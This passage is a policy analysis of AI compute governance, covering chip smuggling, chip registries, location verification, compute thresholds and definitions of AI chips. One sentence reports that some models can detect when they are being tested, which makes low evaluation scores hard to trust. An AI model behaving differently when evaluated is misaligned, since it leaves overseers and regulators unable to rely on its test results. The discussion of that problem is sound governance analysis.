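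Satellites can spot sites with 10,000 or more H100s by their buildings, substations and waste heat, and inspectors can visit any factory that uses a suspicious amount of electricity. Neither method works for a cluster of 100. At that size and below, Scher and colleagues would rely on compulsory reporting, sales records, payments to owners who hand over their chips, undercover operations and surveillance of the black market. They expect whistleblowers to be especially helpful to foreign inspectors, who cannot count on the local authorities to be honest.

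MIRI writes that finding clusters of 10,000 chips is probably fairly easy, but that finding clusters of 1,000 is uncertain and finding any below 100 may be quite hard. It concedes that the 16-chip line "probably isn't reliably monitorable". MIRI's draft includes an estimate that smugglers alone had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and even the lower figure is enough for 6,250 clusters of 16.

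A rule that inspectors can't fully enforce can still be useful. Most universities and companies would register because the law required it, which would leave fewer places to search. An inspector who found 200 undeclared chips in a warehouse could establish a violation without proving what the chips had been computing. Under a registration threshold of several thousand chips, the same warehouse would be legal.

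### Universities and small firms

This threshold would cover universities and start-ups, which high thresholds exempt. A university lab with three eight-chip servers would have to declare them, get approval before selling them, and probably move them to a monitored site. At 40% utilisation, its 24 H100s would reach 10^22 operations in about 12 days of 16-bit training. To train for longer, the lab would have to open its code and data to inspectors and wait for both the American and the Chinese representative to approve.

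Scher and colleagues consider the move to shared sites a modest burden, because many organisations already use chips remotely through cloud companies. They also allow exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and the technical body could give middle-band runs for these uses a presumption of approval. The rule would affect very few individuals, since very few own 16 H100s.

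This is more reassuring for hobbyists than for academics. A computer scientist who works on more efficient training methods would face both the register and the research restrictions, and an exception for medical AI wouldn't help. The burden is easier to justify if the treaty prevents a catastrophe, but universities would bear it long before anyone could know whether the treaty had prevented one.

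### States that do not join

A country outside the treaty could keep its chips, hire researchers who had lost their work in member countries, and continue towards superintelligence while more cautious countries paused. Its companies could undersell competitors that had to pay for compliance. Member states could secretly move their own projects there. Because one such project could cause a catastrophe, MIRI accepts that a pause can't fully remove the danger unless it covers the whole world.

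MIRI's main answer is to deny outsiders the hardware. A coalition that included the United States, China and their close allies would control nearly every step in producing advanced chips, from Nvidia's designs to ASML's lithography machines. Outsiders' existing chips would wear out or become obsolete, and could not easily be replaced. Members would also forbid their citizens to assist banned research abroad.

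Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for approved uses, and poorer ones would get help with the costs. Those that stayed out would face trade restrictions, including import bans on their AI services. If a country came close to building a superintelligence, members could escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on the facilities.

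MIRI cites the treatment of North Korea and Iran as precedents, but North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, endured severe sanctions and built nuclear weapons anyway, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge in their notes on withdrawal. A treaty that can't tolerate a single failure needs a stronger precedent. The argument about hardware is stronger, because a country without chip factories can't replace its chips even if it can endure sanctions. But it only works if every country that already has a large stock of chips joins, which MIRI calls vital. Registering a university's 24 chips in a member state would achieve little if a non-member could run 10,000.

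Scher and colleagues wrote that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to any of this. They suggested starting with smaller steps, such as tracking the chips within their own borders and telling each other about major training runs in advance.

The draft also covers individual chips, because so much depends on keeping chips away from outsiders. Monitors would track each new AI chip from the factory until it was installed in a declared cluster. For single chips already in circulation, states would only have to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales, because Scher and colleagues expect few to be unaccounted for once authorities have catalogued the clusters. That expectation is hard to reconcile with their own estimate of smuggled chips, unless most of those are in clusters large enough to find.

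## The case for tracking every advanced chip

Some authors propose monitoring each chip individually, whatever cluster it is in. The owner of eight H100s would appear in the same register as the owner of 100,000.

Supporters of tracking every advanced chip mainly argue that an owner can rearrange a cluster in a weekend, while a chip keeps its serial number for life. A smuggler could use shell companies to buy 2,000 chips in lots of eight, at addresses in different countries. None of those lots would count as a covered cluster under MIRI's draft treaty, but the smuggler could then install all 2,000 chips in one building. An authority that had recorded every sale would at least know that the chips existed and whom to ask about them.

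Tracking individual chips would also remain more reliable than estimating cluster size if developers learn to train models across many sites. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) predicts that such training will make it hard to tell how large a cluster is, but will have less effect on checks of where each chip is. Tracking would also cover only a small share of chips. The paper cites an estimate that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, or fewer than one in 400,000.

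Most of this work comes from people concerned with US export controls, which bar the sale of the most advanced chips to China. Even a single chip in Shanghai can be a violation, so they care much more about which country a chip is in than about the size of the cluster it belongs to.

### How many chips go astray

The most detailed public estimate of smuggling comes from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have supplied about a tenth of the computing power for training that China acquired that year, though the estimates range from 1% to 40%.

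The estimate comes from a simulation run many times with different assumptions. It models two smuggling routes. In the first, smugglers set up shell companies that buy fairly small lots from resellers and ship them on. In the second, they set up a real cloud company outside China, buy large lots directly from server makers, and divert part of each delivery. The number and size of deals come from press reports where possible and from the authors' own judgement elsewhere. A separate search of three Chinese online marketplaces found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but the paper describes this data as patchy and probably unreliable.

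The median estimate deserves little weight because it extrapolates from a few reported deals. The lower end is much better supported. One smuggler reportedly handled an order of 2,400 H100s worth $120 million, and Singapore arrested three people over servers worth $390 million.

Later criminal cases also suggest that large numbers of chips are being smuggled. In March 2026 US authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two colleagues. According to *AI Chip Smuggling*, by the British think tank BISI, prosecutors allege that the three diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to China in 2024 and 2025, using forged documents and dummy equipment to pass audits. At $50,000 per chip, the price in the smaller order, that would be about 50,000 H100s. Within days, the authorities arrested three more people over 750 servers worth about $170 million.

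These are allegations, and hard evidence is scarcer. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that C4ADS, a nonprofit that studies trade records, traced only $13.4 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips through Southeast Asian routes between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS also linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American and Singaporean officials are investigating. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says Nvidia has counted all its chips there. Outsiders can't check that claim, but a registry would make that possible. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers, for *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the initial export.

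### A registry with random inspections

Fist and Grunewald had already proposed a registry of exported chips in CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023). It would work like this:

1. Exporters report each sale of a covered chip to BIS, which records the chip's ID and its owner.
2. Owners report when they resell, destroy or lose a chip.
3. Every two weeks BIS picks IDs at random and gives the owners short notice to present those chips.
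4. Owners mail the chips to the nearest of about 30 US trade offices around the world. Inspectors could also visit, which is more reliable but more expensive.
5. Officials check the ID, look for tampering, confirm from the package receipts where the chip came from, and send it back within a day or two.
6. If a chip doesn't arrive or fails the check, BIS can investigate its present and past owners, inspect the site, or temporarily bar the owner from buying more.

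Mailing chips in for inspection works only if the deadline is too short for someone to bring a chip back from China. It should disrupt data centres little, because they already replace chips that break, and CNAS estimates that inspections would require 10 to 100 times fewer swaps than ordinary failures do.

BIS would not have to find every missing chip, only enough to notice a large loss. Suppose that smugglers have taken N chips out of a total stock of S. The chance that one random inspection misses them all is 1 − N/S, and the chance that n inspections all miss them is that figure multiplied by itself n times. To detect the loss with confidence p, BIS therefore needs

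n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

CNAS estimated the stock of exported controlled chips in 2023 at about a million. If 10,000 of them were missing, 229 inspections would give a 90% chance of picking at least one missing chip. To catch such a loss within six months, BIS would have to repeat these inspections twice a year, checking about 460 chips annually, or roughly one in 2,000.

The same formula gives the effort needed to detect smaller losses from a stock of a million:

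| Missing chips | Inspections every six months | Inspections per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 230 | 460 |
| 1,000 | 2,300 | 4,600 |
| 100 | 23,000 | 46,000 |

The largest programme that CNAS describes could inspect 30,000 chips a year. That is enough to detect a loss of 1,000 chips, but not 100, let alone 16, the size of cluster that concerns MIRI. Registering every chip therefore doesn't give an authority control over all of them. Still, a registry with random inspections has an advantage over the power measurements that Baker and colleagues discuss. A fixed percentage error in those measurements hides more chips as the world's stock grows, whereas BIS can keep detecting losses of the same size by inspecting more chips. If the stock grew to ten million chips, about 4,600 inspections a year would still reveal a loss of 10,000.

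The calculation assumes that a smuggled chip stays on the register as if its owner still had it. An owner could instead report it as scrapped. CNAS estimates that about 5% of A100s, an older Nvidia chip, fail each year in heavy use, so a company with 10,000 of them could report 500 a year as scrapped without attracting attention. To prevent this, a registry would need a rule on broken chips like the one in the draft treaty.

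### Timing a signed reply

Inspectors can physically examine only a small sample of chips, but location verification lets an authority check many more without touching them. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains how.

The manufacturer stores a secret key in each chip. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message over the internet. The chip signs a reply with its key and returns it, and the server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, so

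maximum distance in km = 200 x round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its request, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. It may be much closer, because cables take detours and equipment adds delays. The owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its replies, but can't make a signal in fibre go faster.

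This makes the method better at ruling out locations than at finding a chip. IAPS illustrates this with real network measurements and a landmark in Osaka. A signal from a data centre in Tokyo took 4.665 milliseconds one way, which puts the chip within 933 kilometres of Osaka and makes a location in China implausible. A signal from Shanghai took 24.24 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 4,848 kilometres. That area includes most of East Asia, so an official would have to investigate further.

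Landmark servers have to be closer together near restricted countries. A chip within 1,000 kilometres of Madrid can't be in China, but one within 1,000 kilometres of Seoul could be, because the Chinese city of Qingdao is only about 600 kilometres from Seoul. IAPS thinks that a few dozen servers would be enough worldwide and that existing AI chips could probably support this method after a software update. GPS would be more precise, but data centres block the satellite signals, and researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment.

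### False alarms and false replies

Internet traffic doesn't take the shortest path. IAPS found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. By the formula, a chip with a 356-millisecond delay could be up to 35,600 kilometres away, farther than any point on Earth. So an honest owner with a poor connection can fail the test repeatedly. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, also identifies frequent false alarms as a likely problem.

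False alarms become more common if the authority guards against cheating. A smuggler might send replies by radio or laser link, which can be faster than fibre. To allow for this, the authority can assume that replies travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 kilometres per millisecond. No link can be faster, but IAPS estimates from its own trials that more than half of honest chips might then fail. In its Tokyo example, the distance limit grows from 933 to 1,400 kilometres, so the test can no longer rule out Shanghai, which is about 1,360 kilometres from Osaka.

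A better attack is to steal the chip's key. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an owner who could read the key might copy it to another chip in a permitted country, which would respond to location checks while the original was used in China. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each chip by small differences in its hardware instead. They identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

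A missing reply is harder to interpret than a slow one, because a smuggled chip may look exactly like one that is switched off, in a crate, on a failed network, or in a data centre that its owner has cut off from the internet for security. Older chips may also lack the secure key storage that the method needs, and nobody who has already smuggled chips into China will install the update.

Officials can use the registry to look up who owns a chip that doesn't respond and where it should be, then question the owner or send an inspector. The registry also makes cheating harder, because the owner has to make the chip appear to be at one particular address rather than anywhere outside China. IAPS expects the registry and location checks together to deter most companies that fear getting caught. It doesn't expect them to stop a determined state, though it thinks a state would have to spend more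 and would sometimes make mistakes.

### The bills in Congress

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. His version would have given companies six months to add location verification to export-controlled chips, according to MeriTalk. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0.

In early December 2026 the act was close to becoming law but had not passed. Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it, with minimal changes, to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The leaders had not yet released the final text.

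The version offered to the House in June indicates what the law might require. The Michigan congressman Huizenga (2026) proposed it as an addition to the defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. It covers data-centre AI chips and the computers that contain them, identified by export-control categories 3A090, 4A090, 5A002.z and related ones. It leaves out central processing units, network switches and anything not designed or marketed for data centres.

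Within a year, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered product that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism could be a location check by landmark server, a periodic inspection, or a periodic statement from a company that it can account for all its chips. The company making the statement would have to be American or one that Commerce considers reliable. Commerce could also approve other methods and use different ones for different regions and companies.

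The text would allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a registry of the location and current user of each covered product. Commerce could demand the necessary information from designers, sellers and distributors. It could also waive the requirements if they overburdened American companies while foreign competitors sold enough unmonitored chips.

Laiba Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the committee's similar version for asking for "periodic" inspections. An owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move or borrow chips beforehand. Rehman is a blogger who admits having no legal experience, but the point is sound, and the alleged use of dummy servers in the Super Micro case supports it. CNAS's scheme avoids the problem by giving owners only short notice of which chips they must produce. Huizenga's text does not stop Commerce from choosing random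 inspections when it writes the rules.

The text also excludes chips inside the United States. That makes sense for a law against smuggling, but a regime meant to detect dangerous training anywhere would have to include them. Otherwise the authority would know where a Malaysian company keeps its chips but have no record of those in the largest American data centres.

Another bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected when their original information about chip smuggling leads to a penalty. BIS would have to open a formal investigation of any credible report within 60 days, and employers could not punish staff for lawfully reporting. The Senate passed the bill in May 2026 and sent it to the House, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Whistleblowers could reveal schemes that neither inspections nor timed replies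 catch, such as a company falsely reporting chips as scrapped.

### Nvidia's objections and its own tracking

Eastland reports that Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had argued that tracking chips was untested and possibly not technically feasible. It was fair to call tracking untested. Even O'Gara and colleagues, who favour more work on location checks, say it is an open question whether the methods can handle millions of chips without too many false alarms.

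The feasibility objection is weaker. IAPS concluded in 2024 that a software-only system was feasible and fairly cheap, and Nvidia has since built one, Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in December 2025 to help data centres monitor their hardware. According to Tom's Hardware, the software estimates the chips' locations using network delays and data from the chips. In November 2026 Nvidia reportedly began requiring Southeast Asian cloud companies to use it if they wanted official partner status.

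On 30 November, the week Huang was due to testify to Congress, Nvidia said it would require all "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. BIS inspectors could then use it to confirm the chips' identity and location. Nvidia also promised physical checks after delivery but announced no penalties for customers who refuse, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*.

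The requirement targets the right customers, since diversion by a cloud company of part of its deliveries is one of the two routes in CNAS's model. It does less about shell companies that buy from resellers. Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 processors at the time of the announcement, about as many as one leading developer used in early 2025 and a tenth of CNAS's estimate of exported chips in 2023. Nvidia has thus shown that it can deploy tracking software widely among willing customers. This doesn't show how well the software resists an owner who wants to deceive it, and Nvidia's description of it as a program that customers install themselves raises doubts.

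Huizenga's text also limits what Commerce may demand. It does not direct Commerce to require hardware changes for location checks, or a "kill switch" that could disable a chip remotely. Companies would still have compliance costs, but tracking could help them sell more chips. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* argues that BIS has to restrict exports to dozens of countries because it can't tell where chips go after export. If it could, it might allow more sales to countries it now treats as smuggling risks.

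### Chips that stay where they should

A chip can be where its owner says it is and still do work that the authority wants to prevent. Chinese companies have rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which lets them train models without importing any hardware. A timed reply from such a chip in Malaysia would correctly show its location, but not who was using it. A timed reply that places chips within a circle 1,000 kilometres wide also cannot show whether 10,000 of them are in one building or spread over 500 buildings, although the addresses in a registry could.

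In November 2026 the Commerce Department made some of its rules depend on who uses the chips. On 17 November it announced limits on shipments to countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to a Reuters report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. The rule took effect two days later. According to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, it requires a licence for certain shipments to foreign data centres that supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China or some other countries. An operator may also need a licence to start using covered chips already on its site for such a customer.

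The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would let the Commerce Department regulate remote use of chips directly. Nvidia has reportedly told cloud companies to keep at least 51% of their computing services with customers outside China. Officials need the cloud companies' customer records to enforce any of these limits, because the same chip can serve a Malaysian hospital in the morning and a Chinese AI developer in the afternoon without moving.

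## The case against relying on compute

An authority that knew where every advanced chip was and who rented it would still have to decide which customers to examine more closely. Most laws so far have based that decision on the number of operations used to train a model. Sceptics think this number is a poor and worsening guide to what a model can do. Most of their criticism concerns training-compute thresholds and applies less well to chip registries.

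### Thresholds that age quickly

The computer scientist Sara Hooker called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), one of the best-known early critiques. Her evidence was that small models kept overtaking large ones. Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers set in training), easily beat Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. On a public leaderboard, the best score among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

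These comparisons are weaker than they look, because a parameter count measures a model's size, not the compute used to train it. Training a small model on far more text can take more operations than its size suggests. Hooker's stronger objection is that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Scaling laws couldn't justify the choice, because they don't reliably predict a model's abilities.

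When Hooker wrote, no deployed model had passed 10^26 operations, and she worried that thresholds set too high would have no practical effect. That part of her critique is out of date. Maldonado reports in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that Grok 3 became the first model past 10^26 in February 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that by the end of 2028, 81 models will have passed that threshold and 165 will have passed the EU's threshold of 10^25. Lawmakers have nonetheless kept copying the 10^26 figure, which Illinois and a draft federal bill now use. Hooker has since renewed her argument in *On the slow death of scaling*, which Dubach (2026) discusses in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*.

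Dean Ball, who later joined the White House science office, thinks any fixed compute threshold leaves regulators with a dilemma (*Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, in Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional). As compute gets cheaper, regulators have to raise the threshold to keep start-ups below it. But developers also learn to do more with less compute, so models below the new threshold soon match the ones that originally worried regulators. Ball's example is that much smaller models had matched GPT-4's scores on key benchmarks within 18 months.

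Ball's main example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have put safety duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released its first o1 models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Ball thought the bill would have covered neither of the two versions then available, although its stated purpose was to regulate the next generation of models. He concluded that the bill was "becoming outdated before it even became law".

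Ball accepted the 2023 executive order's threshold as a plausible first draft because its purpose was to get a few leading companies to talk to the government. He objects to using compute thresholds in laws that impose real costs on developers and are supposed to last.

### What a training total leaves out

When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training took 90% to 99% of the compute used to train a model, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Regulators could then see who was building larger models by following purchases of chips and energy, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains, and could roughly predict how good the models would be. In an article written with staff of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI gives three reasons why this no longer works well:

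- Some uses of compute add much more capability per operation than others, but a total counts every operation equally.
- Developers use compute in ways that affect a model's abilities but fall outside its own pre-training and post-training.
- A deployed model's abilities also depend on its tools and on how much compute it can use for each answer.

Reasoning training is the clearest example of unequal returns. A developer gives a pre-trained model problems, often ones whose answers a computer can check, and uses reinforcement learning to make successful attempts more likely. The model gets better at writing out long chains of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of graduate-level science questions and 50% on hard competition mathematics. Its reasoning model o1, at the strongest setting, scored 77% and 95%. Epoch AI believes that o1 started from GPT-4o and that the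 extra training took less than a tenth of the pre-training compute, though OpenAI has confirmed neither. Part of the gain came from letting o1 work longer on each question.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek provides a better-documented case. Reinforcement learning raised its R1-Zero model's score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, using about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. The underlying model, DeepSeek-V3, took about 3 x 10^24 operations to train, so the total rose to about 3.6 x 10^24. Both figures are below the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the threshold would not have flagged the improvement.

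By 2025 a newer flagship model could use less training compute than the one it replaced. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning methods let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance. As an illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could match an older one that had cost $200 million and $2 million. At that ratio, a model trained with about 2.2 x 10^25 operations could match one trained with 2 x 10^26, but California's law would apply only to the older model.

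Some of this mismatch may be temporary. Compute for reasoning training grew about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. Once the two use equal amounts of compute, another tenfold increase in post-training makes the whole run more than five times larger, an increase few developers can afford to repeat. Epoch AI therefore expected total training compute to start growing again. The laws in the EU, California and New York also count post-training compute.

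None of these laws counts the compute used for inference. A user who lets a reasoning model work longer on a problem often gets a better answer, with no further training. Tools also improve results without further training. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes a model a much better programmer by giving it access to software tools and databases.

Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", also escapes most counts of training compute. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how a developer could exploit this by training a teacher above the threshold, never releasing it, and selling a student that falls below. A law that covers the developer because it trained the teacher would limit this tactic, but it wouldn't help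 when the teacher belongs to someone else. Anthropic has accused the Chinese company MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for distillation. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but the 2026 amendments dropped them.

Legislators who tried to count all the compute used to train a model would have to decide what to include. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, list some of the questions. If a run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, do the repeated operations count twice? Does a failed experiment on the model count? If a model keeps learning after release, is all its later use training? Each question has several reasonable answers, and states that chose different ones would disagree about which models their laws covered.

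### How developers divide their compute

Training a released model takes a surprisingly small part of a developer's budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies:

| Company and period | Spending on research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
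| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

Final training runs here include post-training. The rest of the money went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. The Chinese companies' totals come from their stock-market filings, but OpenAI's comes from press reports. Because experiments often leave chips idle, final runs probably account for a larger share of the computing operations than of the spending shown here.

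OpenAI also spent $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, according to reports collected by Epoch AI, so final training runs took only about 7% of its compute budget. In 2025 it split its compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan report industry estimates from mid-2025 that post-training took 10% to 20% of training compute, up from about 1% when governments first adopted thresholds.

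A regime that covered inference would have to include chips that only run models, and there are many of them. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If half of them served users, OpenAI alone used about 870,000 for inference. OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute, and Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute together had probably less than half. An authority that monitored only the leading developers would miss most of the chips that could run a capable model.

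Small clusters are a harder problem, because running one copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unregistered, can hold a model with almost 640 billion parameters at 16 bits each, or twice as many at 8 bits, allowing for some working space. A group that had stolen or downloaded a very large model could therefore run it without having to register its chips. To detect such a group, the authority would have to track individual chips, and this would show only that the group owned sixteen of them.

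### Rules based on a company's size

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. Their rules would apply to any developer that spent more than a set amount per year on AI research, or on compute. They think five to ten American firms build the most advanced systems.

Regulating companies by how much they spend on AI research avoids most of the problems of counting compute, because spending on failed runs and synthetic data is included in the total. It also suits duties that have little to do with any one model, such as keeping new algorithms secret or stopping an employee from sabotaging safety systems. The regulator would need audited accounts, a definition of AI research, and rules to stop companies from splitting their spending among subsidiaries.

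However, companies that follow the leaders can spend much less. OpenAI spent about 35 times as much on research compute as MiniMax, so a trigger of $1 billion a year would have covered OpenAI but missed both Chinese companies in the table. California and New York already base their rules partly on company size, through a $500 million revenue test, but only for developers that have passed 10^26 operations. A trigger based on compute spending also relies on compute, measured in dollars.

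### Rules based on what models can do

Maldonado wants Congress to have a federal standards body define frontier models by their dangerous capabilities and update the definition regularly. Hooker would combine compute with test results in a risk index and examine the top 5% to 10% of each year's models. Her threshold would adjust automatically, and regulators could plan for a fairly steady workload. But a fixed percentage could include harmless models in a year with few dangerous ones and miss dangerous models in a year with many.

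Either approach needs agreed tests and access to the models. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that legislators can define the dangerous properties yet, because researchers still disagree about what they are and how to measure them. They also expect these properties to appear during training, when models are hardest to assess. Some models can now detect when they are being tested, so a low score is hard to trust. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) treats test results as a reason to investigate further, not as proof that a developer has obeyed the rules.

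### Limits on research

If better methods keep making compute thresholds obsolete, governments could restrict research into them. Scher, who co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, examines how states could check each other's compliance. He lists 28 measures, including rewards for whistleblowers, international search warrants, sting operations, auditors stationed inside AI companies, and automated review of their code.

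The experiments are easy to hide. Scher cites a finding by his colleague Peter Barnett that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He calls clusters of that size "effectively undetectable". Inspectors have a better chance of detecting later experiments, because many ideas that work at small scale fail at large scale, and researchers need more chips to find out which. Inspectors could also monitor the researchers, since Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier. That would become less useful if AI systems took over the research.

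Limiting research is the most intrusive of the alternatives. Scher warns that governments could use the same powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate science. A regime would also still need chip monitoring, because inspectors would have to cover virtually all the relevant clusters to check that nobody was using AI models for banned research, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. He presents research limits as an addition to chip controls.

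### What compute is still good for

Heim and Koessler reply that it is misguided to ask whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds, because regulators can use compute to decide which models to test. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was still a leading model, argues that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. GPT-5 is an exception, but it came from the same company as GPT-4.5, so a threshold that GPT-4.5 had passed would still have led regulators to OpenAI. Compute thus remains a useful way to find leading developers even when it ranks their models badly, though it is much less useful for finding a company that distils someone else's model.

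Compute has a clearer advantage over other measures when rival states monitor each other. A military AI project doesn't publish its accounts, and outsiders can't test a model they don't know exists. But chips need buildings and electricity, and inspectors can count them. This supports counting chips more than counting operations. Ansari points out that the American and European thresholds relied on figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical check.

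Counting chips also avoids several of the sceptics' objections, because a chip stays on the register whether its owner uses it for pre-training, reinforcement learning, failed experiments or inference. The more capability developers gain outside the main training run, the stronger the case for monitoring hardware regardless of its use, as the executive order's cluster rule did.

Supporters of compute monitoring reply that using a model on a large scale takes many chips, even if running one copy takes few. OpenAI needs about half of its enormous fleet of chips to serve around a billion users, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply it. Running thousands of copies of a leading model to attack computer networks, or to do the work of a research laboratory, would require a cluster large enough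 for inspectors to have some chance of finding it. But someone who wanted a model to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous would need only one copy, which might run on a single server.

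## What counts as an AI chip

A monitoring regime needs a legal definition of the chips it counts, whether it counts single servers or clusters of 100,000 H100s. In an appendix, Baker and colleagues say the ideal definition would cover all the compute that could enable a serious violation and nothing else. They regard finding it as an open research problem, though one on which others have already done much work. Their examples of edge cases include the older A100, the RTX 5090 gaming processor and general processors with powerful AI modules.

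AI chips are hard to define because they don't do anything unique. Training or running a large model consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. A gaming processor does much the same to draw a scene, and a supercomputer does it to simulate the weather. AI chips are faster at it, keep more data in fast memory and exchange more data with one another. But these are differences of degree, and a chip maker can change each separately.

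| Chip | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Interconnect bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,840 | 80 GB | 3.4 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,370 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Nvidia A100 | 4,990 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 600 GB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,000 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | about 780 GB/s |
| Google TPU v7 (Ironwood) | 36,900 | 192 GB | 7.4 TB/s | 1,200 GB/s |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 6,700 | 32 GB | 1.8 TB/s | 128 GB/s |

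The figures come from the makers' published specifications and leave out sparse operations. Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip reads its own memory, in terabytes per second.

The RTX 5090, a gaming processor, has a higher TPP than the A100, which companies bought by the thousand to train models. The H20 has by far the lowest TPP in the table, although it has more memory than an H100 and higher memory bandwidth. Ranking the chips by memory size or by interconnect puts the RTX 5090 last, where most people would want it, but only because the table lists so few chips.

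### Speed and interconnect

US export rules are the best record of what happens when a government defines "AI chip", because billions of dollars in chip makers' sales to China depended on each version of the definition.

The first version came in October 2022 and combined two measures. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence for China if it met both of these conditions:

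- its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length, came to at least 4,800
- it could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, not counting memory

The first condition is an early form of TPP. A chip meets it by performing 300 trillion 16-bit or 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The rule used the highest speed the maker advertised, excluding sparse figures, so it avoided the ambiguity in the later executive order's cluster threshold. The A100 slightly exceeded the threshold for the first condition and exactly met the threshold for the second condition.

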